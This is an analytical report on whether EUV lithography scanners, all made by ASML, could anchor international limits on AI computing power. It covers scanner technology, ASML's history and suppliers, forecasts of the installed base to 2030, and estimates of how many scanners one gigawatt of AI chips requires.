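# EUV lithography scanners as a long-term basis for international limits on AI computing power

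## What EUV scanners do and why they might anchor AI rules

An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Chipmakers use these machines for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems. The Dutch company ASML makes all of them. Governments that wanted to limit the computing power going into AI could therefore try to regulate how many scanners exist, where they are and what they print. Whether this could work depends on what a scanner contributes to a chip, why only one firm sells it, and whether a rule about machines would stay effective longer than a rule about AI models.

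### Printing one layer of a chip

A chip begins as a small patch on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 300 millimetres across in modern production. The factory, or fab, builds up the circuit on the wafer one layer at a time. ASML's annual report for 2025 lists seven steps for each layer. The fab lays down a film of material, coats it with photoresist (a chemical that reacts to light) and sends the wafer through the scanner, which projects the pattern onto the resist. It then bakes and develops the resist to fix the pattern, etches away excess material with reactive gases, may use a beam of ions to alter the silicon's electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

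The pattern is on a mask, a plate that works roughly like a photographic negative. The scanner shines light through the mask or reflects light off it, shrinks the image and focuses it on a rectangle of the wafer a few centimetres across. It then moves the wafer and prints the next rectangle. One pass over the whole wafer is called an exposure.

How fine a pattern the scanner can print depends mostly on its light and its optics. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the formula that engineers use, the Rayleigh criterion:

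CD = k1 × wavelength / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process. Engineers lower it with better masks and illumination, but its physical limit is 0.25.

The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanner sends light of 193 nanometres through a film of water. The water makes an aperture above 1 possible, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, and the optics reach 1.35. The formula puts the physical limit at 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres. The immersion scanner in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* already gets down to 38, so there is very little room for improvement. The type of EUV scanner that fabs now use in volume, called Low-NA, has an aperture of only 0.33, but its much shorter wavelength lowers the limit to 0.25 ×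 13.5 / 0.33 = 10.2 nanometres. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives 13 for the actual machines, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32. A newer series with an aperture of 0.55 prints finer features.

DUV machines can get below 38 nanometres by multi-patterning, which means splitting one fine layer into several coarser exposures. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports ASML's estimate that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation (a trade name more than a measurement) takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. Each extra step uses masks, resist and time, and adds another chance of a defect. At that generation, at least, EUV's advantage is in cost, speed and yield. Chipmakers can still make such chips with DUV, so a rule that covers only EUV scanners would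 not fully prevent their production.

The short wavelength also makes the machine very hard to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors. Each mirror has over 100 layers of material and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. To make the light, lasers hit 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turn them into plasma.

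### From scanner to accelerator

The designer of a processor for training AI models, such as Nvidia, supplies the pattern, and a fab exposes it on a wafer in rectangles of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, the field size in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. The biggest AI processors fill nearly all of that rectangle. A 300-millimetre wafer has enough area for 82 of them but fits fewer because its edge is round. EUV scanners print the most intricate layers and DUV scanners print the rest. After months of processing, workers test the wafer and saw it into chips, some of which are defective. A packaging plant mounts the good ones beside stacks of memory chips, whose makers have also begun to use more EUV, and the finished module, an accelerator, goes into a server in a data centre. The number of accelerators that an hour of scanner time produces therefore depends on the number of EUV layers, the share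 of good chips and the supply of memory.

### How ASML became the only maker

In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, presented early results from making images by bending X-rays. According to VerWey, the audience hardly believed that anyone had done it. The same year, AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed a related project to the US government. The review was "extremely negative", with one objection being that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micron (100 nanometres).

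Private companies then funded EUV research. Intel approved 200 million dollars for it in 1992. After the Department of Energy stopped its funding in the mid-1990s, Intel led a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed 250 million dollars to the American national laboratories. Nikon and Canon of Japan were the leading sellers of lithography machines at the time, but the US government would not let the consortium license its results to Japanese suppliers. ASML, whose home country both sides saw as neutral, joined in 1999 in return for promising a factory in the United States and 55 percent American components in its future EUV machines. The consortium's former head later wrote that shutting out the Japanese "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment". Trade politics as well as engineering therefore contributed to ASML's monopoly.

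ASML's competitors dropped out over the following decade. ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography tools, in 2001. Nikon had bet mainly on printing with electron beams, which it gave up in 2005. Canon left the EUV race by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. Suppliers had quoted prices of 15 to 20 million dollars per machine in 2001, but the first pre-production system, in 2010, cost 120 million. Even ASML ran short of cash, and in 2012 its three biggest customers committed money in exchange for shares, with Intel putting in 4 billion dollars and Samsung and TSMC (the Taiwanese contract chipmaker) 1 billion each.

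ASML dates its NXE series, the Low-NA line, from 2013, when it shipped the first production model. That model was too slow for factories. According to Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), an account on ASML's site, engineers had to bring the light source to 250 watts before a scanner could expose 125 wafers an hour. ASML shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, and the first consumer product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started the programme at ASML in 1997, admitted that he had once promised volume production for 2006. According to ZEISS's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025), work on the mirrors has taken thirty years since a workshop in 1995, when EUV was still considered technically unfeasible.

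That phone came 22 years after ASML started its programme. I think 22 years is a poor forecast of how long a newcomer would need, and it could be too long or too short. Part of the delay came from lost funding, and part came from engineers stretching DUV further than anyone had expected, which made EUV less urgent. A follower would also know from the start that tin plasma and multilayer mirrors work. But a follower would lack ASML's suppliers, who number in the thousands and make most of the machine.

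### The pacing objection

Treaties take years, while AI developers replace their models within months. Regulation scholars call this kind of mismatch between law and technology the pacing problem, which *The Moral Check* (2026) traces to work by Collingridge in 1980 and by Marchant and colleagues in 2011. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation usually needs years of drafting, negotiation and implementation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contrasts the years needed for multilateral rule-making with AI development cycles of months or even weeks.

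Diplomacy on AI and cyber security has been slow. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) treats as a landmark, took about two years to negotiate before it opened for signature in September 2024. Cyber security talks have taken longer. A UN expert group first met in 2004 and produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015, and its successor's work is still non-binding. The opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express concludes that such a process cannot keep up with a technology that changes every few months. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would move too fast for governments over the next ten years. One respondent cited the EU's AI Act, which took several years to draft and which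 many people still considered rushed.

The unit in which a rule is written can also become outdated during negotiations. Several existing rules set a threshold on the computing operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), itself a draft treaty, cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall about threefold each year. If negotiators fixed a ceiling on the size of a training run and then took two years to finish, as the Council of Europe did, a developer could by then reach the same capability with about a ninth of the operations. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.2 on its own. Developers can now also improve a model's results by using more computing power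 when it answers questions, which a ceiling on training does not limit.

### The slower clock of the machines

This objection applies to rules about models, but the machines used to make the chips change much more slowly. Low-NA scanners have had the same wavelength and aperture since 2013. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* shows further models with that aperture planned for 2032 and 2033, and forecasts that Low-NA machines will print most EUV layers well into the 2030s. Throughput does change. The model of about 2021 exposes 160 wafers per hour, the current one at least 220, and the one planned for 2032–33 at least 330, which is roughly a doubling in eleven or twelve years. A separate high-productivity model, if it arrives as planned, would expose at least 400, or two and a half times the 2021 figure. On the estimate above, algorithmic efficiency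 changes by more than that in a single year.

Scanners also last a long time. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past thirty years are still in use, and ASML's *History* mentions machines from the 1990s that still run in customers' fabs. The figure covers every type, most of them DUV. EUV scanners are too new to have proved as durable, but nothing suggests that owners scrap them early. For a treaty, this means that a count of scanners stays valid for years, but also that a halt to new sales would leave the existing machines running.

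EUV capacity changes slowly, but it can grow without new machines. ASML has upgraded scanners already installed in fabs to a faster specification, so the same scanner can print more chips next year than this year. A rule that counted only machines would miss that increase.

### Four tests for an anchor

An anchor is a physical quantity on which negotiators fix a rule so that the rule keeps its meaning while everything around it moves. A good one has to pass four tests:

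1. It is scarce. Few units exist, few producers can add to them, and nobody can quickly switch to a substitute.
2. It is countable. Outsiders can establish how many units there are, and where, with an error that is small compared with the limit.
3. It is slow to change. A number in the text means about the same thing several years after signature.
4. It is tied to what the rule limits. When the quantity rises or falls, so does the thing that worries the parties, by a factor that someone can estimate.

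Scarcity looks like the easiest of these for EUV scanners to meet. ASML shipped 48 in 2025, and no one else sells any. But the scanners must be hard to replace as well as hard to copy, and DUV multi-patterning is a partial substitute, though slow and expensive. Their size makes them much easier to count than an AI model's weights, which are a file that anyone who holds it can copy. According to VerWey, a single EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. How slowly scanners change depends, as the upgrades show, on whether negotiators count machines or the wafers each can expose in a year.

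A limit on EUV scanners is difficult to tie to AI. The scanners also print chips for smartphones and ordinary computers, so their number caps the output of advanced chips but does not determine how many go into AI. The link weakens further as computing requirements fall, because the same chips support more capable models each year. Every choice of anchor seems to involve a trade-off. A direct test of what a model can do would be tied most closely to the danger, but it would also go out of date fastest. Moving back along the supply chain, from models to training runs to chips to the machines that print them, makes counting easier and keeps a numerical limit meaningful for longer, but it adds steps between what is counted and the danger. Scanners are near the far end of that chain, so the usefulness of limiting them depends on whether someone can put defensible numbers on each step.

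## Counting the scanners and forecasting how many will be built

A treaty on scanners needs a count of existing machines and an estimate of how fast that count will grow. ASML reports how many machines it sells each quarter, so outsiders know the yearly additions fairly well. They know much less about the total in service, which the industry calls the installed base, and even less about who owns each machine.

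### The installed base and its owners

In the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that chipmakers had "something like 250 to 300 EUV tools already". He gave no derivation or list of owners. If we take the midpoint of his range, 275, as the installed base at the start of 2026, the error could be 25 machines in either direction, or about 9 percent, and the true number could also lie outside the range.

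A more careful count would start by adding up the yearly EUV system sales in ASML's annual accounts since 2013. This total would include nearly every machine customers have bought. The number still installed should be slightly smaller, because owners may have retired some of the slow early models.

Yearly output stayed flat in 2025 but should rise in 2026. ASML (2025) told investors in July 2025 that it could meet that year's demand with about as many Low-NA scanners as in 2024. It shipped 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 in 2026, an increase of almost half.

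Few companies own EUV scanners. TSMC is ASML's top customer, and Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) names Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as the others now booking capacity, mostly for memory chips. Intel also uses EUV to make its advanced chips. Elon Musk may join them with a proposed chip plant called TeraFab, which has not yet produced anything.

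The number of EUV scanners in each country is harder to estimate, because ASML reports regional sales by revenue and for all types of machine together. Tom's Hardware reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan accounted for 32 percent of equipment sales, South Korea for 31, China for 23, the United States for 13 and the rest of Asia for 1. China's share consists entirely of DUV machines, since export controls keep EUV scanners out of the country. Excluding China, Taiwan's share is about 42 percent, South Korea's 40 and the United States' 17. These shares are a rough guide to where new EUV scanners are going, but a poor guide to where the existing 275 or so are, because the figures still include DUV machines and a single quarter can reflect one company's building schedule.

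An analyst could instead estimate the number of scanners from fabs' production. Patel says that a 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, and that a scanner in practice exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. A fab that starts 100,000 such wafers a month therefore needs about 40 scanners. But if its scanners exposed 150 wafers an hour, 20 would be enough. The method is therefore useful for checking a company's declared list of machines but too imprecise to replace it.

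### Ways to miscount

A scanner can enter ASML's sales figures months after it ships. ASML builds the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, reassembles it and tests it again, which Patel says takes "many, many months". The sale may therefore be recorded in a later quarter than the shipment. ASML's forecast of 65 for 2026 refers to shipments, while the 17 EUV machines that Tom's Hardware reports for the third quarter are sales. At 65 machines a year, a lag of one quarter moves about 16 of them from one calendar year into the next. The lags mostly cancel out over several years, so they have little effect on counts of the installed base. Under a treaty with annual quotas, however, the recording date could determine whether a government appears to have kept its quota.

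People also confuse figures for Low-NA scanners with figures for all EUV scanners. ASML's total of 48 for 2025 consists of 44 Low-NA and four High-NA machines. ASML's plans for the coming years, including the 65, cover only Low-NA machines, whereas Patel's range does not separate the two series. Adding the plans to Patel's range leaves out the High-NA machines still to come, of which there could be several dozen by 2030.

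ASML sold 266 new lithography systems and 25 used ones in the first three quarters of 2026, according to its first-half results (ASML 2026) and third-quarter figures. Its summary doesn't break down the used systems by type, but most were presumably DUV. Reselling a refurbished scanner moves it to a new owner without changing the world total, unless the machine had been idle. As EUV scanners age, a second-hand market for them could develop, and counting sales alone would then overstate the installed base and record some machines in the wrong country.

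Revenue is a poor basis for estimating the number of scanners sold, because published prices vary widely. ASML took in $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, an average of $270 million each. Dividing that revenue by the $200 million price given in Khaleej Times yields 23 machines, and dividing it by Patel's $300 million to $400 million yields 11 to 15.

### What limits ASML's output

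Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor division of the German optics maker, is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators, collectors and other critical optical parts. ASML writes in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of systems it can produce, and that if Zeiss could not deliver for a prolonged period, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) quotes this passage. The dependence is real, because only two sites in the world, Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany, can build the optical columns. The report's wording alone proves little, since companies list even unlikely disasters in the risk section of an annual report, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

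An EUV mirror takes months to make, and the process does not scale easily, according to *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (2026) by Paul van Gerven, who edits the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. He writes that Zeiss has held up scanner production twice before, first when EUV became ready for factories in the previous decade and chipmakers ordered more machines than Zeiss could equip, and again during the pandemic chip boom.

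New buildings take even longer to complete than mirrors. In May 2022 Zeiss broke ground on an expansion at Oberkochen that will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. Zeiss (2026) announced in July that staff were moving into the first building, an office block. The others will follow in stages. Zeiss has still been delivering more from its older sites. ASML's purchases from Zeiss rose from 3.33 billion euros in 2023 to 4.41 billion in 2025, although higher prices and the larger optics of High-NA machines probably explain part of the increase.

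ASML cannot order Zeiss to add capacity because a foundation owns Zeiss's parent company, so it finances some of this growth through loans and advance payments. At the end of 2025 Zeiss SMT owed ASML 1.91 billion euros in loans, up from 1.44 billion a year earlier, and had received 1.19 billion in advance payments for optical columns. Together, the loans and advance payments equal about three fifths of Zeiss SMT's revenue in its last financial year. In May 2025 the two companies made the loans for new capacity interest-free, with repayment expected over seven or fifteen years.

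Zeiss and ASML both deny that optics are now the constraint. A Zeiss executive told Bloomberg that the company could expand further if necessary. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October 2026 that Zeiss was not the limiting factor, according to Khaleej Times. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers. Their denials are consistent with the annual report if Zeiss has prepared for the output ASML currently plans, but they are not evidence that Zeiss could supply twice as much. Every scanner needs a set of optics that takes months to make, so Zeiss's deliveries limit how many scanners ASML can ship some months later.

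Other parts also come from very few places. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, makes the light source. The stage that moves the mask comes from Wilmington, Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. The investor blog post *asml q2 2026* (expansestocks, 2026) adds Trumpf for the lasers and VDL for mechatronics (the combination of mechanics and electronics), and calls the supply chain highly specialised and hard to scale. It gives no capacity figures, so it is weak evidence about how close either supplier is to its limit. ASML can decide for itself how much to invest in Cymer, but it has to negotiate with Trumpf, VDL and Zeiss.

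Patel attributes slow growth partly to a shortage of specialists, who take a long time to train; he guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people on this work. He also thinks that companies along the supply chain discount what their customers tell them because they have lived through booms and busts. The AI developers ask for a certain amount, Nvidia prepares for a little less, and each supplier further down prepares for less again. Suppliers can drop this caution much faster than they can train mirror polishers. A forecast that treats both constraints as fixed will be too low when suppliers change their minds, as seems to have happened in 2026.

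### Getting more machines out of the same building

ASML has been shortening the time it needs to build and test a scanner. In July 2026, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told journalists that a few quarters earlier, a machine had taken about 22 weeks from the start of clean-room production to shipping (TNW, *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*). ASML wants to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks by testing less, converting clean-room cabins from research to production, and removing delays at suppliers.

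Simple arithmetic shows how much the shorter cycle contributes. If output is steady, then:

machines under construction = machines finished per year × build time in years

Suppose each of the 44 Low-NA scanners ASML finished in 2025 took 22 weeks to build. ASML would then have had about 19 (44 × 22 / 52) under construction at any time. If it built the same number at a time but took 15.5 weeks for each, it could finish about 62 a year. To finish 110 a year, it would need to build about 33 at a time. Annual output would then be 2.5 times as high as in 2025, with the shorter build time contributing a factor of 1.4 and the larger number under construction a factor of nearly 1.8.

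The calculation assumes that ASML used all its places in 2025, which it may not have done. Even so, it shows that faster assembly alone cannot deliver the plan. ASML also has to fit more machines into its clean rooms while building more DUV machines in the same complex. The gain from the shorter cycle comes only once, and now that ASML has cut seven weeks of testing and waiting, another seven will be harder to cut.

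### The plans for 2027 and 2028

On 15 July 2026 ASML announced that it was planning to add 30 percent to its Low-NA EUV capacity of around 65 machines for 2027, and was "investigating" another 30 percent for 2028. Analysts on that day's call put the resulting totals at 85 and 110, and Dassen accepted the 85 as a fair balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could do. Fouquet said both increases would fit into the existing buildings (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). ASML wants to raise output of DUV immersion scanners by the same percentages, from about 130 in 2026 to roughly 170 and then 220, which matters to anyone who hopes to make advanced chips without EUV.

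Three months later, in October, Fouquet told investors that the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes him as saying that ASML has "to do more", especially in 2028 and beyond. According to Khaleej Times, the company is considering perhaps a dozen machines on top of the 110. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, but the first phase will not open until 2029. Until then, the existing clean rooms limit output, probably to around 120 Low-NA scanners a year.

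ASML's order book makes the next two years easier to predict. *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that chip equipment arrives 18 months to two years after it is ordered, so factories are now receiving what they ordered around 2025. By July ASML had nearly all the Low-NA orders it could fill in 2027 and many for 2028. It now demands down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. Some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030, but ASML is declining for now. Dassen said he did not want to fill those years with orders from the first few customers and then have to turn away the next one.

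There are reasons to doubt how long the shortage will last. The main evidence for it comes from ASML, which sells the scanners and has just finished negotiating higher prices with its key customers, to take full effect in 2028. TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, reports that investors are sceptical of the "very high" expectations for 2028 and 2029, and points to the difficulty of financing and powering new data centres. Chipmakers also need fabs to house the machines, and Samsung does not plan to start its first fab at Yongin, in South Korea, until 2029. If new fabs are delayed, scanners could arrive late or go to another customer, although the down payments make cancellation expensive.

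### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of EUV output have a poor record. At an investor day in 2022, ASML said it planned to have capacity for 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025. SemiAnalysis noted at the time, in *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, that these were capacity targets, and doubted that ASML could ship so many or that customers would want them. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, 53 percent of the target, and fewer than 490 of all other kinds.

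The shortfall seems to have come mainly from a lack of demand. At the peak of the pandemic boom, ASML could meet only about half of its customers' demand. It responded by preparing an expansion that it could activate when needed (van Gerven 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). The boom then ended and the orders did not come. Newer scanners could also print more wafers than older ones, so customers got the extra capacity they wanted in 2025 without buying more machines. Some of the space ASML prepared then probably allows it to promise 110 machines from its existing buildings now.

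In 2026 the error went the other way, and forecasts underestimated growth. In his March interview Patel expected about 70 EUV machines that year, 80 the next and, even with "very aggressive" expansion of the supply chain, only "a little bit over 100" by the end of the decade. His estimate for 2026 was a little high, but four months later ASML was working on 110 Low-NA machines for 2028, two years before he expected production to reach about that level. ASML had not foreseen the growth either. Expansestocks notes that only a few quarters before announcing these plans, its management could not confirm that there would be any growth in 2026. In April Fouquet promised shareholders to avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", but by October he was conceding two years of shortage.

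Forecasters were roughly right about the coming year but badly wrong about three or four years out, once by almost half. A capacity plan predicts output better when customers want more scanners than ASML can make. In 2025 they wanted fewer, so the capacity target was irrelevant to output. In 2027 they appear to want more, so output should be close to the target. Whether that is also true in 2028 depends on the AI boom continuing.

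### A projection to 2030

Adding ASML's planned output to the midpoint of Patel's range gives a projection of the installed base. The table assumes that annual output stays at 110 scanners after 2028, that owners retire no machines, and that High-NA scanners add nothing.

| Year | Scanners added | In service at year's end | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
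| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 21% |
| 2030 | 110 | 755 | 17% |

The installed base grows from 275 scanners at the start of 2026 to nearly double that in three years, or about 25 percent a year. Over the whole five years, it grows about 22 percent a year. Growth slows at the end only because the forecast assumes that output stops growing, and ASML's new campus makes that assumption doubtful.

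An error in the starting figure matters less over time. Starting with 250 scanners gives a total of 510 at the end of 2028, and starting with 300 gives 560, so the uncertainty shrinks from ±9 percent to less than ±5 percent. One bad year of output also has a limited effect on the total. If ASML missed its 2028 plan as badly as it missed the 2025 target, it would ship about 59 machines instead of 110, and the total at the end of that year would be 484, about 10 percent lower. The accumulated stock is therefore much easier to forecast than any single year's shipments. Patel, for example, expected about 700 scanners by 2030, only 7 percent below the 755 in the table, even though his forecast of when output would reach 110 was two years too late.

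The forecast for 2030 depends more on assumptions about output. If the AI boom faded and ASML stayed at 65 machines a year, there would be 600 scanners at the end of 2030. If ASML kept raising output by 30 percent a year after 2028, it would ship 143 machines in 2029 and 186 in 2030, for a total of about 864. The higher figure looks like an upper bound, because Zeiss would have to equip nearly three times as many machines as in 2026 and ASML would have to fill its new campus almost as soon as it opened. The lower figure would require customers to abandon orders on which they have already made down payments.

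### Whether supply grows slowly

ASML now plans to increase annual scanner output 2.5 times between 2025 and 2028, and faster models and upgrades will add further capacity. People who favour scanners as a basis for limits often assume that ASML can build only so many. Patel makes a strong version of this claim, saying that the supply chain behind the machines "simply cannot expand" quickly. The claim is wrong if it means that output can grow only a few percent a year.

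Suppose treaty talks began in January 2027 and took two years, about as long as those for the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The installed base would grow by 57 percent in that time, from 340 to 535 scanners. A ceiling based on the number of scanners at the start of the talks would require owners to switch off 195 machines, nearly all of them new and together worth tens of billions of dollars. Negotiators would almost certainly set the ceiling at the larger number instead. Each year of delay therefore raises the realistic starting limit, by 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

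The supply of scanners grows slowly compared with algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves an estimated threefold each year, or 27-fold over three years, while the number of scanners does not quite double. Supply also responds slowly to demand. Customers' interest in more machines has been rising since early 2026, but the extra buildings it prompted will not add to output before 2029. A government that wanted many more scanners than ASML had planned would have to wait about two years for them, and its rivals would learn of the increase in advance from the order book and the building sites.

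A treaty can therefore rely on a fairly predictable rise over about two years, and on much less after that. Negotiators could write the expected growth into the text as a permitted total for each year, and defend the figures for 2027 and 2028 with the order book. For 2029 and 2030 they would have only ASML's intentions, which the company has said it will update on 10 June 2027.

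## Converting scanners into AI computing power

Negotiators can learn little about AI from the projection of 755 scanners at the end of 2030 without an estimate of how much computing power that many machines can produce. In his March 2026 interview, Patel made this conversion for Nvidia's Rubin generation of AI chips. He measured computing power by the gigawatts of electricity that a data centre full of the chips would draw, then calculated the wafers, exposures and scanners needed to make them.

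### From a gigawatt to exposures

Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of the 3-nanometre generation, about 6,000 of the 5-nanometre generation and about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the processors' working memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, 20 of them with EUV, which makes 1.1 million EUV exposures. The other wafers bring Patel's total to roughly 2 million.

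He does not break down the remaining 900,000, but two other sources can be used to check them. *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites reports that SK Hynix uses four EUV layers in one recent generation of DRAM and five in the next. *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026), an unsigned article from Live in the Future, puts the 5-nanometre process at more than ten EUV layers.

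| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre processors | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 5-nanometre chips | 6,000 | about 10 | 60,000 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4 to 5 | 680,000 to 850,000 |
| All | 231,000 | | 1.84 to 2.01 million |

Patel's total holds if most of the memory uses five layers. Memory takes about 40 percent of the exposures, so a rule covering only processor fabs would leave out a large share of them. The total also depends on the version of the process. Live in the Future reports about 25 EUV layers for TSMC's original 3-nanometre process, about 19 for a cheaper later version, and an expected 20 to 22 for 2-nanometre chips. At 25 layers, a gigawatt would take about 2.3 million exposures.

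With Patel's 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, one scanner makes:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 = about 590,000 exposures a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 scanners for each gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5. The same scanners can print chips for another gigawatt the following year, so a limit on scanners limits how fast the world adds computing power. The total computing power in service can keep rising for as long as the scanners run.

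Rules on AI usually measure computing power in operations, so the gigawatts must be converted into operations per second. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers reserved for smartphone chips on TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 could instead make about 700,000 Rubin processors, or about 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, Patel's 55,000 wafers would yield about 350,000 processors, each with 2.8 kilowatts for itself and its share of servers, networking and cooling. This power figure is plausible, but it only weakly confirms Patel's estimate because Chiam, Xie and Wang work at his firm. Patel puts a Rubin processor at about 5,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for AI. One scanner working for a year would then supply about 100,000 processors, with a combined speed of about 5 × 10^20 operations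 a second.

### Why fabs fall short of the rated speed

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of what ASML advertises. At 150 an hour, with the same 90 percent uptime, a scanner makes about 1.18 million exposures a year and a gigawatt requires 1.7 scanners. At 230, the speed that Live in the Future gives for the current model, a scanner makes 1.81 million exposures a year and a gigawatt requires 1.1 scanners. The choice of throughput changes the conversion by a factor of three, more than the choice of any other number in the calculation.

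Part of the gap comes from the dose, the light energy that each square centimetre of resist receives. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* states the current model's throughput at a dose of 30 millijoules. Very fine patterns often need more, because at low doses random variation in the number of photons leaves ragged edges and defects. At a higher dose, the scanner has to move the wafer more slowly under the light.

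ASML's ratings for an older model show how much this matters. ASML rates the NXE:3400C at 170 wafers an hour, but at a dose of 20. Its successor, the NXE:3600D, exposes 160 an hour at a dose of 30, and ASML describes that as 15 to 20 percent better than the NXE:3400C at the same dose. The older machine must therefore manage only about 136 an hour at 30. Its time per wafer rises from 21.2 seconds to 26.5, so every extra millijoule adds about 0.53 seconds. The rest of the time goes on moving and aligning the wafer:

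seconds per wafer = 10.6 + 0.53 × dose

At a dose of 60, this comes to 42 seconds a wafer, or 85 wafers an hour, half the rated speed. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour corresponds to a dose of about 70 on this machine. Newer models have stronger light and faster stages, so they lose less of their rated speed.

The number of fields on the wafer also matters, since the scanner has to stop and move between them. A chip design that leaves a quarter of the 26-by-33-millimetre rectangle empty needs a third more fields to cover the same wafer.

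Scanners don't expose wafers all the time. Chen suggests that engineers may have to stop the machines periodically to remove contamination. Scanners are also idle until wafers and masks arrive. Chen says a fab can assign one scanner to each EUV layer and add machines in complete sets. A fab using a process with five EUV layers then adds five scanners at a time, and some of them are partly idle whenever it needs less than a full extra set.

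### Other estimates

A planning rule from ASML gives a result close to Patel's. Live in the Future reports that in 2018 ASML told customers to expect one scanner to support about 45,000 wafers a month for a single layer. That is 540,000 exposures a year, or 3.7 scanners per gigawatt. ASML's machines could then expose about 125 wafers an hour, or 1.1 million a year if they never stopped, so the company apparently expected fabs to achieve about half that output. Live in the Future raises the figure to between 55,000 and 60,000 wafers a month for today's faster machines, which would reduce the need to about three scanners per gigawatt. The rule is second-hand and eight years old, but ASML had no reason to understate what its machines could do.

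Chen estimates a much lower throughput. In March 2026 SK Hynix disclosed an order for nearly 12 trillion won (about 8 billion dollars) of EUV scanners, enough for about 40 machines. The company reportedly plans to add at least 100,000 wafers a month by early 2027, with five EUV layers each. Chen assumes that it will use 20 of the scanners for this expansion. Twenty machines form four sets of five, one for each layer, so each machine has to process 25,000 wafers a month, or about 43 an hour at 80 percent uptime. If the scanners could process 58 an hour, three sets would have been enough. Chen concludes that in practice they process fewer than 58 wafers an hour, and in any case well below 100.

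This reasoning depends heavily on the assumed 20 machines. If those scanners are meant to serve 200,000 wafers a month, the same calculation gives 87 an hour. Given the usual wait for chip equipment, scanners ordered in March 2026 would also arrive too late for early 2027, unless the filing formalised an earlier agreement. Chen himself finds the filing odd, because SK Hynix placed the order with a branch of ASML that does training and repairs. His figures work out to 5 to 6.7 scanners per gigawatt, which is probably too high.

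In another article, by contrast, Live in the Future estimates about 1.4 million exposures per scanner a year, or 392 million for an installed base of 280. This equals 160 wafers an hour, day and night, and implies 1.4 scanners per gigawatt. Scanners could reach that rate only by running near their rated speed almost all the time.

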